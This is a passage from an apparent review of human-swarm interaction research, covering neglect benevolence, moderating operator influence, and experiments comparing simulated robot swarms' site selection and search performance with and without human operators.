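and the best moment $t^{*}$ is the one that makes $T$ smallest. The swarm shows neglect benevolence if $t^{*}$ is later than zero. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this happens in a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the distances involved, as with the robot above. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best moment. Thome (2014), in a student poster with the same title, describes a small demonstration with TurtleBots, wheeled robots that formed a square and then a line.

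The calculation requires knowing how the swarm moves and where every robot is. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) points out that it also requires working out how long the swarm would take to settle for each of many possible command times. The survey suggests that an operator could instead use rougher signals: the time since the last command, how closely the robots are following the intended direction, and how well they are keeping together.

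*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could find the right moment to give input to a shape-changing swarm without calculating it. Participants learned to approximate the best timing, and displays that showed how close the robots were to agreement could improve people's performance. According to a summary posted by Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli's doctoral thesis instead uses software to choose both a sequence of swarm behaviours and how long each should last. The thesis also found that an attacker could shift the point on which the whole swarm agreed by changing only when some of the robots updated their positions.

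The experiment by Walker and colleagues gives weaker support. Each of the 21 participants did the search once with no delay, once with commands taking ten seconds to reach the swarm and the picture taking ten seconds to come back, and once with the same delay but a screen that also predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
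| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked to one another, and is zero when the swarm has split. The delay made operators wait to see what each command had done, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. Yet operators found fewer targets with the delay, which also forced them to steer by an outdated picture. With the prediction, they gave about a third fewer commands than without any delay and found nearly as many targets. The extra commands therefore seem to have achieved little, but operators did not find more targets by waiting. A cleaner test would make some operators wait without delaying what they see.

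Operators also differed in how often they used the spacing command. Those who used it often covered more ground, but their swarms were further off the intended heading. Others let the headings settle and accepted a looser swarm. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

$T(t)$ leaves out harm that occurs while the operator waits. A swarm flying towards a hazard, for example, may lose robots. The proof also doesn't cover best-of-n decisions, because recruitment isn't linear. Its speed depends on the number of supporters multiplied by the number of robots still free to join them. If the group is drifting towards a mediocre site, an operator who waits will have more supporters to win back. But there is also a reason to wait, with language-model agents as well as swarms, because the group may correct itself if left alone.

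### How much influence to give the operator

Timing matters less if a bad command can do only limited damage. *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) studied this in honeybee-style swarms that work from a central hub. Such a swarm tolerates faults because it doesn't depend on any one robot. Letting one operator command all the robots removes that protection, because an operator who is mistaken, distracted or malicious can ruin the whole mission.

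Their remedy is shared control, in which the robots combine the operator's input with what they find themselves. Suppose an operator learns that the hub will soon come under threat and places a beacon to draw the robots to a safer area. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and settle on a poor site nearby, missing a better one that is also safe. If it is too weak, they may choose an attractive site that is still under threat.

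Crandall and colleagues drew hypothetical curves of how fault tolerance might fall as the operator's influence grows. In the best case, it stays high until influence becomes quite strong. They also proposed limiting this influence in practice by having beacons expire, letting some robots ignore them, and making the operator wait before placing another. This wait also enforces a little of the patience that neglect benevolence requires.

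A swarm of 100 simulated robots ran without an operator in ten environments, 30 times each. In eight of these, 58% to 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site, and in most cases almost all the rest were lost in traps. In the other two, fewer than 9% chose the best site and about 70% chose a worse one, because an adequate site lay near the hub and the best one was farther away, near traps and obstacles. An operator could help most in those two environments, though a warning about the traps would have saved many robots in the others too.

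*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) compared two beacons in a similar simulated swarm. The weak beacon attracted 80% of the exploring robots that came within its range. The strong one also sent robots out from the hub towards the beacon and made them ignore sites outside its range. The difference between their effects grew over time, because few robots are still exploring late in a decision and the weak beacon has almost none left to attract.

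They then simulated an operator who kept pushing the swarm towards one site, whatever the robots reported. With the strong beacon, the operator could make the swarm choose any site, however bad. With the weak one, the swarm chose the best site more often. In another test, the operator tried to draw robots to an excellent site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one.

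The results were less clear with human participants than in these tests, which seem to favour weak influence. Ashcraft and colleagues gave the strong beacon to 36 people in three groups. One group could have eight beacons active at once and another only one. The third could also have only one, but a program limited how many robots could follow it until earlier followers returned. Each participant did the task with a correct map, with a map that left out some sites, including the best, and with a map that showed every site but got most or all of their qualities wrong. The table gives the number of trials, out of 12, in which the swarm chose the best site.

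| | Correct map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | Beacons per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 | 19.5 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 | 4.9 |
| One beacon with limiter | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5.7 |

People with eight beacons placed about four times as many as people with one, and their swarms chose the best site in 69% of trials, compared with 61%. The type of influence made no significant difference overall, but its effect depended on the map. With a correct map, one beacon was enough, and in four of the six failures with eight beacons, the swarm ran out of time before reaching a decision. With a faulty map, more beacons probably helped because people could send robots to check several places. A wrong label does little harm if a robot soon visits the site and reports its true quality. The groups were small, though, and only eight of the 36 possible comparisons between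 cells were significant.

In the same environments, the swarm chose the best site in 60% of trials with an operator and 34% of runs without one. The gain was large, but Ashcraft and colleagues had designed the environments to be hard for the swarm and to contain patterns that a person could recognise. The swarm alone missed the best site about two times out of three, so operators had more bad decisions to correct than good ones to overturn.

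Before the study, Ashcraft and colleagues tested the limiter with two simulated operators. It raised success from about a third to 52% for one that kept backing the site marked best on its map, and from under half to 63% for one that updated its choice as robots reported back. With real people, the limiter produced the lowest success of the three arrangements, at 50%. It sometimes left them too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. The designers had built it to contain operators who kept pushing one site at a time, but the participants were often more careful and inquisitive than that.

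### Directing the operator's attention

Software could direct operators to robots that need help but that they would otherwise overlook. Swamy and colleagues built such software by extending their model of how operators choose which robot to help. Twelve participants first drove one simulated robot through a video-game course of hazards and health packs, and the robots learned to imitate their driving. The participants then managed four robots, few enough to watch at once, and the software learned from their choices which situations they thought most urgent. Finally, they managed 12 robots, sometimes choosing for themselves and sometimes letting the software switch them to a new robot every 15 time steps.

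The fleets did significantly better when the software chose the takeovers. Participants found the work easier, rating it 4.5 out of 7 against 2.9 when they chose for themselves. They also felt more successful, but that difference largely disappeared once they saw their scores. The takeovers supplied new driving data, but robots retrained on data from software-chosen takeovers drove only slightly better, and the difference wasn't significant.

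The method assumes that an operator's choices with four robots are good and that the same priorities hold with 12. If those priorities are poor, the software can at best copy them. It also scores each robot separately, which suits robots working in separate places. In a swarm, the robot most worth helping may be the one whose errors are affecting its neighbours, which a separate score would miss.

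In their 2011 study, Crandall and colleagues tried to calculate better choices for operators rather than copy the ones operators made, which they had already seen go wrong with eight robots. Their model used data from the first experiment on how robots fared with and without help, how long each kind of help took, and how long operators needed to switch between robots. They then searched for the best order of priorities in each of the eight minutes. The 24 possible orders per minute give about 110 billion combinations, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and alters the most promising candidates. According to the model, operators who followed the resulting plan would score nearly three points more.

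Twelve new participants tried the plan with eight robots. In one version of the task they chose robots freely, in another the screen highlighted recommended robots, and in the third they pressed "Next" and the software picked a robot. Scores were slightly lower when the software picked, but the differences between the three versions were not significant.

Two of the model's assumptions had failed. A computer upgrade between the experiments had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for one visual task from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues could correct the model for that, but it still overestimated the number of objects collected. The model had also assumed that changing the order of help wouldn't change how long help took. But when the plan chose the robot, participants needed time to work out what that robot was doing, so each interaction took about 1.6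 seconds longer than when they chose freely. With the measured times, the model's predictions fitted the results, but those times were known only after the experiment.

When the screen only highlighted robots, participants' choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% without recommendations. Eight of the 12 participants liked this version best, and some said it drew their attention to robots they would have missed. Eight liked the automatic version least, although it lowered their reported workload. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators' attention, not dictate it. The experiment supports this mainly as a precaution against faulty models, since guided operators didn't score significantly higher either.

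In a pilot study by Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, people found highlighted suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching. The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A person who takes over a robot in a video-game course mainly needs to see what is in front of it. In the building, the operator had to know which object each robot was fetching and whether it could still get out in time, and choosing the robot was part of keeping track of this.

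## Experiments on swarms choosing between sites

Researchers have seldom compared a swarm's choices with and without an operator. The fullest comparison is a site-selection experiment by Cody and colleagues. They released the study in 2020, and an ACM journal published a version with the same main results in 2021 as *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection*.

### The task and the three models

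Cody and colleagues recruited 28 people from around Vanderbilt University, most of them aged 18 to 30. Each person supervised four simulated collectives of 200 drones at the same time. A collective had to find the best site within 500 metres of its hub, move the hub there, and choose again from the new location. Each starting hub had four sites 150 to 350 metres away, with values from 0.7 to 1.0. The drones judged these values with a 10% error, so at first a site worth 0.9 could look as good as one worth 1.0.

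The best site was the closest to the hub in easy decisions and the farthest from it in hard ones. Hard decisions expose the collective's bias towards nearby sites.

The operator saw a map with a square for each collective and each site. Sites with higher values had greener squares, and a blue area showed how much support each site had. Operators influenced the collectives with the "investigate", "abandon" and "decide" commands described earlier. They could issue a "decide" command only after 30% of the drones favoured a site. This rule slowed operators down more than it restrained them, because six "investigate" commands could supply the 60 drones needed.

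Each operator completed three 20-minute trials of 12 decisions, with a different model controlling the drones in each:

- **The original model** uses the simple recruitment rule described earlier.
- **The bias-reducing model** makes two changes. Drones that return from a nearby site wait before they recruit others, which removes their head start. Supporters of a distant site also try to recruit more often.
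- **The operator-driven model** switches recruitment off. The drones still find and assess sites, but the operator has to build up support for one and then give the "decide" command.

In the bias-reducing model, the recruitment probability for site $i$ becomes

$$P_i=\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}}\cdot\frac{v_i N_i}{N},$$

where $d_i$ is the site's distance from the hub and $d_{\min}$ the shortest distance at which a site can lie. In the earlier example, an excellent site with 20 supporters was losing to a mediocre one with 40, by 0.10 to 0.14. If the excellent site is 350 metres away and the mediocre one 150, the new rule gives 0.23 and 0.14, and the group drifts the right way.

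Cody and colleagues established a no-operator baseline by running the original and bias-reducing models alone on 28 trials of the same kind, ten times each. The operator-driven model has no baseline because it can't choose a site by itself.

### Accuracy and speed

The table shows how often the collectives chose the best site.

| Model | All, alone | All, with operator | Easy, alone | Easy, with operator | Hard, alone | Hard, with operator |
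|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 78.6% | 70.5% | 95.3% | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| Bias-reducing | 74.6% | 88.4% | 76.7% | 94.4% | 64.0% | 81.4% |
| Operator-driven | – | 92.9% | – | 95.9% | – | 88.5% |

Operators improved accuracy with both models and at both levels of difficulty. The largest gain was 49 percentage points, on hard decisions with the original model, which almost always got them wrong without an operator. The gain on hard decisions with the bias-reducing model was 17 points.

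Operators' interventions reduced errors less with the bias-reducing model mainly because there were fewer errors to correct. On hard decisions, operators cut the error rate by about half with either model, from 93% to 44% with the other model and from 36% to 19% with the bias-reducing one. On easy decisions, they cut it by about 80%.

The figures for all decisions probably understate how much operators helped. A collective's later decisions depended on where its earlier ones had taken it, so the supervised and unsupervised runs contained different mixes of easy and hard decisions. With an operator, 57% of the original model's decisions were easy. Judging by the averages, the share was probably higher without an operator, which would have made the unsupervised collectives' overall results look better.

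On hard decisions, improving the algorithm raised accuracy at least as much as adding an operator did. The bias-reducing model without an operator chose the best site 64% of the time, compared with 56% for the original model with one. The bias-reducing model was slower, though, as the next table shows.

| | Original | Bias-reducing | Operator-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per easy decision, alone | 2.2 | 4.2 | – |
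| Minutes per easy decision, with operator | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Minutes per hard decision, alone | 3.2 | 5.8 | – |
| Minutes per hard decision, with operator | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Commands per decision per minute | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Overrides per operator in 12 decisions | 4.79 | 2.21 | 5.00 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 58.3 | 57.1 | 50.6 |

Operators slowed the original model on hard decisions and sped up the bias-reducing model on all decisions. Slowing the original model made sense because, without intervention, it quickly settled on a poor nearby site even after its drones had found the best one, and its rare successes tended to come in longer decisions. The bias-reducing model already favored the best site more often, so operators could save time by speeding it up.

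### What the operator supplied

These results favour the view that an operator supplies something the group lacks, which here was mostly a side-by-side comparison of the sites. The screen combined the drones' reports into one shade of green per site, and a distant site looked just as green as a nearby one of the same value. An operator who could see both only had to pick the greener site within the collective's range.

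A short program could do much of that too. Cody and colleagues didn't test one, so the experiment can't separate the value of human judgement from the value of having the reports in one place. The operators also had no private information that would have been hard to give to a program, such as news of a change in the mission.

Operators may also have helped by stopping two collectives from heading for the same site, which could happen because their search areas overlapped. Roundtree and colleagues, who describe the same task, explain that the first collective to move took the site and the other had to return to its old hub, but both were counted as having made a decision. They told operators to prevent this. Unsupervised collectives had nobody to prevent it, which might explain why operators helped so much even on easy decisions, where the bias towards nearby sites favours the right answer.

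The simulation also used favourable conditions. The sites never moved or changed in value. The drones flew at a constant 60 kilometres an hour for at least an hour, whereas Cody and colleagues put the flight time of many commercial drones at about 25 minutes. An operator with outdated or incomplete information about the area would find it harder to choose the best site.

### Which commands made the difference

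Overrides probably contributed only a small part of the gain in accuracy, which came from all the commands together. With the original model, operators gave 0.44 "investigate", 0.10 "decide" and 0.02 "abandon" commands per minute. Only "abandon" can be an override under Cody and colleagues' definition. "Investigate" is a redirection, and "decide" usually finishes a choice the group is already close to making.

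On hard decisions with the original model, collectives also did better when operators gave more "investigate" commands (a correlation of 0.62) and more "decide" commands (0.36). These correlations don't prove that the commands caused the success. A collective that rushed to a nearby site left its operator little time to give commands, and an attentive operator may have done everything better. But the operators' intervention raised accuracy from 7% to 56%, and it consisted mostly of telling drones to investigate sites.

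Operator skill also seemed to matter more when the collective was weak. Operators who scored higher on a test of spatial reasoning had somewhat more success with the original model on hard decisions (a correlation of 0.36). Cody and colleagues found no such link with the other two models.

With the bias-reducing model, success hardly varied with the number of commands. Cody and colleagues take this as a sign of fault tolerance, meaning that the team does well however the operator behaves. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because all the operators were trying to help, and the collective could still be vulnerable to bad commands. A better test is to deliberately give it a mistaken or stubborn operator, as Ashcraft and colleagues did in simulation.

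### How often operators overrode the collective

An override was an "abandon" command against a site with at least 10% support. Operators averaged 4.79 overrides in 12 decisions with the original model, or about two for every five decisions, and 2.21 with the bias-reducing model, or fewer than one for every five. With the original model, individual totals ranged from 0 to 12.

The drop from 4.79 to 2.21 is encouraging, because the bias-reducing model made about half as many mistakes without operators, and operators overrode it about half as often.

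The figure of 5.00 for the operator-driven model has a different meaning, because many of these overrides were probably operators changing their minds (one person made 18 overrides). The drones couldn't recruit one another, so much of the support for a site came from the operator's own commands, and two "investigate" commands were enough to reach the 10% threshold.

It is hard to say anything firmer about overrides, partly because nobody linked individual overrides to their results. Cody and colleagues write that success with the original model was positively correlated with the number of overrides, but they give no coefficient. Roundtree and colleagues, who reanalysed the data from the other two models, say they could only count overrides per person because they couldn't match them to particular decisions. A correlation across 28 people might show that those who overrode more also succeeded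 more, but not whether any override improved the decision it was aimed at. The only relevant coefficient reported is the weak negative one for "abandon" commands discussed earlier, and it doesn't show that these commands did harm.

The numbers are also inconsistent. Every override is an "abandon" command, so there can't be more overrides than "abandon" commands. But with the original model, operators gave 0.02 "abandon" commands per minute. Over 12 decisions of about 3 minutes each, that makes only about 0.7 per operator, far fewer than the 4.79 overrides.

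Roundtree and colleagues' reanalysis gives the number of commands per decision directly, and the mismatch remains:

| Model | "Abandon" commands per decision | Implied number in 12 decisions | Reported overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-reducing | 0.09 | 1.1 | 2.21 |
| Operator-driven | 0.17 | 2.0 | 5.00 |

One possible explanation is that the researchers left some "abandon" commands out of the rates because they couldn't assign them to a decision, but kept them in the totals per person. Whatever the reason, the true number of overrides is uncertain by a factor of two or more. The finding that operators overrode the bias-reducing model less often also rests entirely on the totals per person, because the rate of "abandon" commands was 0.02 per minute with both models.

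### The same task on a different display

Whether an operator helps may depend heavily on the display. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for the bias-reducing model, with 28 operators using each. The summary display was the one with squares from the original experiment. The drone display showed all 800 drones moving around the map, coloured by activity. Both had pop-up windows with exact numbers.

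Only the group with the drone display was new. The other group's results are a reanalysis of Cody and colleagues' data, so their agreement with the original experiment isn't independent support for it. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, the same team added the operator-driven model to the comparison. The table combines figures from both papers.

| | Drone display | Summary display |
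|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen, bias-reducing model alone | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Best site chosen, bias-reducing model with operator | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Best site chosen, operator-driven model | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per decision, bias-reducing model alone | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Minutes per decision, bias-reducing model with operator | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Minutes per decision, operator-driven model | 5.7 | 5.3 |
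| Commands per decision, bias-reducing model | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Commands per decision, operator-driven model | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Overrides per operator, bias-reducing model | 1.50 | 2.21 |
| Overrides per operator, operator-driven model | 3.75 | 5.00 |

Operators using the drone display helped the collectives decide about half a minute faster but hardly more accurately. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about four decisions out of 336, which could easily be due to chance.

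Roundtree and colleagues nevertheless report a highly significant difference in success between these operators and the unsupervised collectives. The result seems to come from how they compared the two. Each supervised decision scored either 0 or 100, while each unsupervised score was an average over repeated runs, typically around 70. They tested whether scores in one set tend to rank above scores in the other. Three-quarters of the supervised decisions scored 100, which is higher than almost any average, so the test could show a significant difference even if both sets had the same success rate. The gains with the summary display are too large for this to explain.

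The difference between the displays fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across many tasks, in which people add most when they are better than the machine. The operator-driven model gives a rough idea of how well operators choose by themselves. They were right 93% of the time with the summary display, well above the collective's 75%, and they improved its choices. With the drone display they were right 75% of the time, about the same as the collective, and barely improved its choices.

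With either display, sharing the decision did no better than leaving it to the operator. Cody and colleagues found no significant difference between 88.4% and 92.9%, but the later reanalysis, using a different test, found one. The operator-driven trial always came last, so practice may explain some of that gap. The clearer benefit of a collective that can decide for itself was saving more than a minute per decision and at least half of the commands.

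Operators may have done so much worse with the drone display because hundreds of moving drones were too much to follow. They also had a poorer grasp of what was going on, which the experimenters tested by asking a question about once a minute. In the trials with the bias-reducing model, operators answered 65% of these questions correctly with the drone display, compared with 90% with the summary display.

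But the groups differed in more than their displays. The drone group came from Oregon State University, and the experimenters didn't assign people to displays at random. Everyone with the summary display also did a trial with the original model, and half of them did it first, so they had extra practice before using the bias-reducing one. General ability seems a less likely explanation, because the drone group scored slightly higher on spatial reasoning and rated themselves as better at video games.

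The difference in success also seems larger than its practical effect. Sites in these trials had values from 67 to 100, so even a wrong choice could be a fairly good site. The average value of the chosen sites was 90.3 with the drone display and 92.1 with the summary display, which wasn't a significant difference. The benefit of having an operator therefore depends on whether the task requires the best site or a slightly worse one is acceptable.

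Later work on these displays includes a 2024 conference paper, *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, which cites the published version of the experiment.

### Overriding the best site

Some overrides risked doing harm. Roundtree and colleagues report that, with the bias-reducing model, operators abandoned the best site 32% of the time with the drone display and 44% with the summary display, though the difference wasn't significant.

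Neither paper says what these are percentages of, but they must be shares of the sites that operators abandoned. This means that when an operator told a collective to drop a site, it was the best one roughly two times in five. The figures can't be percentages of decisions, because abandoning the best site in 44% of 12 decisions would take about five "abandon" commands per person, and the researchers counted an average of about one. That would also be hard to reconcile with choosing the best site 88% of the time.

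The sample is small. The per-decision rates imply only about 30 "abandon" commands for each display, though there were probably more, since the median operator's figure of 38% with the summary display would be unlikely if most operators had used the command only once. The reported percentages are averages of each operator's percentage, so an operator who abandoned two sites counts as much as one who abandoned ten.

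Even so, an error rate of this size leaves little room for overrides to help. Suppose every override of the best site spoils a decision that would have been right, and every other override targets one that would have been wrong. With 44% of overrides going against the best site, the rest would have to lead to the best site 77% of the time for overrides to break even. With 32%, the rest would have to do so 48% of the time. Nobody measured how often these other overrides led to the best site.

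The assumption is too harsh in some cases. An operator could cancel an "abandon" command, and the collective might not have chosen the best site anyway. Some of these commands may have been good, because when two collectives could both reach the best site, the operator had to steer one away, and the "abandon" command was an obvious way to do that.

Other cases look like real mistakes, and the researchers suggest several causes:

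- Operators had four collectives to watch and questions to answer, so they could easily lose track of one.
- The summary display used only half of each square to show a site's value, which may have made the best site hard to pick out.
- Collectives had Roman numerals and sites had ordinary numbers, and people mixed them up, especially with the drone display.

The drones' early estimates were also unreliable, so an operator who acted quickly could have rejected the best site because it looked mediocre at the time. Operators abandoned the best site more often on hard decisions than on easy ones (49% versus 33% with the summary display, and 42% versus 31% with the drone display). On hard decisions the best site was far away, so reliable reports about it took longer to arrive. Waiting for more drones to return might have prevented some of these mistakes.

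A smaller fault in the system led to wasted commands. When a collective moved, a few drones sometimes got lost and stayed behind. They never received the message that the operator had abandoned a site, so they kept supporting it, and the display never showed its support falling to zero. Some operators repeated the command, apparently because they thought it had failed. With the bias-reducing model and the summary display, repeats made up as much as 22% of one operator's "abandon" commands.

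With the operator-driven model, the best site made up a smaller share of the sites operators abandoned, at 19% with the drone display and 21% with the summary display. Roundtree and colleagues think operators understood the situation better because they were more involved in the decision. Practice is another possible reason, since both groups used this model last.

Roundtree and colleagues conclude that operators succeeded more by building support for good sites than by ruling sites out. Their evidence is only correlational, but the effects of the commands give good reason to expect this result. An "investigate" command for the wrong site moves 5% of the drones, and the others can still recruit them back. An "abandon" command against the best site removes it from consideration until the operator cancels the command or the collective makes its choice.

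### Workload

Operators overrode the bias-reducing model less than half as often as the original one, but they rated the workload almost the same, at 57.1 and 58.3 out of 100. Most of the effort probably went into watching four collectives and working out whether they needed help, which operators have to do even when no help is needed.

The bias-reducing model made the collectives easier to predict. Operators using the summary display correctly answered 90% of questions about what would happen next with this model, compared with 79% with the original model and 77% with the operator-driven one.

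The operator-driven model had the lowest workload score, at 50.6, although it required about twice as many commands per minute. The difference in overall workload wasn't significant, but operators reported significantly less mental demand and time pressure with this model. Cody and colleagues suggest that a collective that chooses autonomously is more demanding to supervise because the operator has to follow how it is choosing and act before it commits to a site, while an operator who controls every choice can work at their own pace.

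This is plausible, but the order of the trials weakens the evidence, because people used the operator-driven model last, after two trials of learning the task. The drone group also used it last, but reported an overall score only slightly lower than with the bias-reducing model (60.4 against 62.1). That group had more to do, since they gave nearly ten commands per decision.

Participants' rankings of the models are inconclusive. In Cody and colleagues' tables, all 28 participants ranked the operator-driven model last for responsiveness, second for performance and first for ease of understanding, and they split exactly evenly between the other two models on each measure. Rankings are rarely this regular, and these may reflect the order of the trials more than the participants' opinions.

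## Experiments on swarms searching and moving

A swarm that searches an area rarely faces a choice with one right answer, so researchers usually score the whole mission, for example by counting the targets the swarm finds. Operators made swarms more accurate at choosing between sites, but had more mixed results when steering them through space. On some maps in one experiment, operators would have done better to give no commands.

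### Foraging with and without an operator

In a 2013 experiment by Kolling and colleagues, 32 people, most of them students, steered simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. A new target appeared somewhere on the map about every four seconds. Robots near a target collected its information, which faded while no robot was close. The score was the amount of information the swarm collected and sent to its base in five minutes.

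The robots moved at random by default, turning whenever they bumped into something. Operators could give them other behaviours, such as stopping, heading for a point or spreading out. Each operator gave these commands either by selecting groups of robots or by placing beacons.

Kolling and colleagues also ran the swarms without an operator. In the simplest version, the robots moved at random for the whole mission, as they would if an operator never used the controls. In a "seeking" version, they moved at random but approached any target they sensed. In a "spreading" version, they steered away from walls and one another, and a robot that sensed a target called in others, up to ten in all. The table shows the share of the available information that swarms of 100 robots collected.

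| Map | Selection | Beacons | Random, no operator | Seeking, no operator | Spreading, no operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49.0% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Two rooms | 37.5% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Cluttered | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 40.0% | 60.4% |
| Corridors and rooms | 35.4% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Clutter and corridors, map unknown | 36.5% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 61.2% |

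On the open map, an idle operator would have beaten the average active one by 15 percentage points with selection and 26 with beacons. Active operators also did worse than the random swarm on the map with two rooms. On the other three maps, the differences between operators and the random swarm weren't significant.

Kolling and colleagues conclude that operators adapted better to obstacles, and the operators' scores did fall less. Between the open map and the one with corridors and rooms, operators using selection lost 14 points and the random swarm lost 35. But the random swarm's larger fall mostly brought it down to the operators' level. On the maps with obstacles, operators using selection scored slightly more raw points than the seeking program, 719 to 695. The seeking program was slightly ahead when scores were measured as a share of the available information, which adjusts for more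 information happening to appear in some missions.

Operators probably did harm on the open map by gathering robots around the targets they could see. New targets could appear anywhere, so the swarm needed to stay spread out, and random movement in open space spreads robots quickly. Operators also had too much to do. About 75 targets appeared in each mission, and Kolling and colleagues estimate that imitating the seeking program with beacons would take about 225 actions, but operators with beacons gave 39 commands per mission and those with selection gave 56.

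Each beacon command affected about 30 robots, compared with 10 for a selection command. A beacon also kept working until the operator removed it, so a bad one could do a lot of damage. Among operators using beacons, those whose commands affected more robots scored lower (a correlation of −0.45). Among those using selection, operators who gave more commands tended to score higher (0.41), though the correlation was only marginally significant.

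Larger swarms were harder for operators to steer. Kolling and colleagues gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors, so that 200 robots had about the same total ability as 50. The programs did about equally well at every size. Operators' share of the information fell from 37% with 50 robots to 31% with 200 using selection, and from 39% to 27% using beacons. With larger swarms, operators moved more robots with each command rather than giving more commands, so their control was less precise.

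The seeking and spreading programs had an unfair advantage, because Kolling and colleagues deliberately left target-seeking out of the operators' controls. They reasoned that designers can't foresee every task a real swarm will get, and that recognising a target, for example in video from a rescue, often takes a person. The random swarm had no such advantage but still beat the operators on two of the five maps.

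### Combining autonomy with direct orders

An operator can also leave the swarm to its own program most of the time and take over only where the program does badly. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, tested this in a search for targets. The swarm could disperse by itself, or the operator could send robots to chosen points. In environments with many obstacles and small passageways, the swarm needed some human influence, but beyond a certain point more influence worsened its performance. Operators did best when they used both modes.

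A likely reason is that dispersing robots fill the open space around them but are slow to find narrow doorways. An operator can send a group through a doorway and let it spread out on the other side. Once the robots are in the right rooms, further orders mostly pull them away from ground they were already covering. Frequent orders can also interrupt a swarm that is still settling, which is the problem behind neglect benevolence. If this explanation is right, the best intervention rate depends on the map, and a rate that works in one building could be too high in an open field.

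In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide a swarm to a target past hazards that could disable robots. Some hazards were scattered around, some moved and some spread. At least one robot ended up closer to the target in 98% of tasks, and more than half of the robots survived in nearly 94%. However, getting one robot closer to the target is easy, and a swarm might often manage it without help. Measuring how much the guidance added would require a no-operator baseline.

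### Trust and taking control

Operators outperformed the autonomous swarm in an experiment that Nam, Li and colleagues reported in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (2018). Twenty people supervised 32 simulated robots that moved as a flock and searched for 100 targets among obstacles. In manual trials, the operator chose the flock's direction. In autonomous trials, a search algorithm chose it and the operator could only watch. In mixed trials, control could pass between the operator and the algorithm. Every 30 seconds, operators rated their trust in the swarm from −10 to 10.

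| | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in five minutes | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Average trust | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Operators found a third more targets than the algorithm did, but they rated the workload much higher than when they only watched.

The mixed trials show little benefit from choosing when to switch. Operators left the algorithm in control 38% of the time. If targets turned up at a steady rate in each mode, switching at random moments would have produced about 0.62 × 74.3 + 0.38 × 55.6 = 67.2 targets, compared with the actual average of 66.4.

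Operators' trust was lower when they switched modes themselves, averaging 1.9 at that moment, than when the software switched for them, at 4.0. This fits the idea that people act when they distrust the swarm. But operators almost never switched without a prompt. The software warned them when the swarm had found three targets or fewer in the past 15 seconds. If the problem lasted, it recommended a switch, and after a ten-second countdown it switched modes itself. Trust may therefore have affected whether people acted before the countdown ended more than whether a switch happened at all. People with lower average trust didn't switch more often.

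Nam and colleagues report that operators followed 99% of the recommendations. That figure presumably counts the times operators let the countdown run out, since the software made about 44% of all switches.

Operators switched modes more often when the swarm was doing badly, because the software measured the poor performance and told them about it. The evidence is much weaker that they also gave more unprompted commands at those times. Nam and colleagues sorted the unprompted commands by the length of the line an operator drew to set a new direction. They took short lines as corrections of the swarm's behaviour and long lines as orders to search somewhere else, which roughly matches the difference between overrides and redirections. They use "intervention" only for the corrections.

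On a 20-point scale, trust was slightly lower when operators made corrections than at other times (4.8 against 5.1 in manual trials, and 3.4 against 4.0 in mixed ones). These differences are highly statistically significant partly because the analysis treats 60 readings per second as separate observations, although trust hardly changes in a sixtieth of a second.

In manual trials, the swarm had found about as many targets when operators made corrections as at other times (40.5 against 39.8). In mixed trials, it had found more (38.9 against 35.2). These figures seem to be running totals, which can only go up during a trial, so they are weak evidence of how well the swarm was searching when a correction was made, and they don't show that corrections followed mistakes.

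Operators may have reacted to how the swarm looked. In manual trials, they corrected the swarm more when the robots' headings were less aligned and the flock was more compact. The pattern reversed in mixed trials. A companion paper, *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, concludes that people tend to judge a swarm by its physical characteristics because they can't clearly see how well it is performing.

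Operators' trust may track a swarm's performance slightly better when they watch the swarm than when they steer it. The correlation between trust and current performance was 0.14 in autonomous trials and −0.08 in manual ones. Nam and colleagues suggest that operators with less to do could follow the swarm's performance better. Still, even at a correlation of 0.14, trust was a very poor guide to performance.

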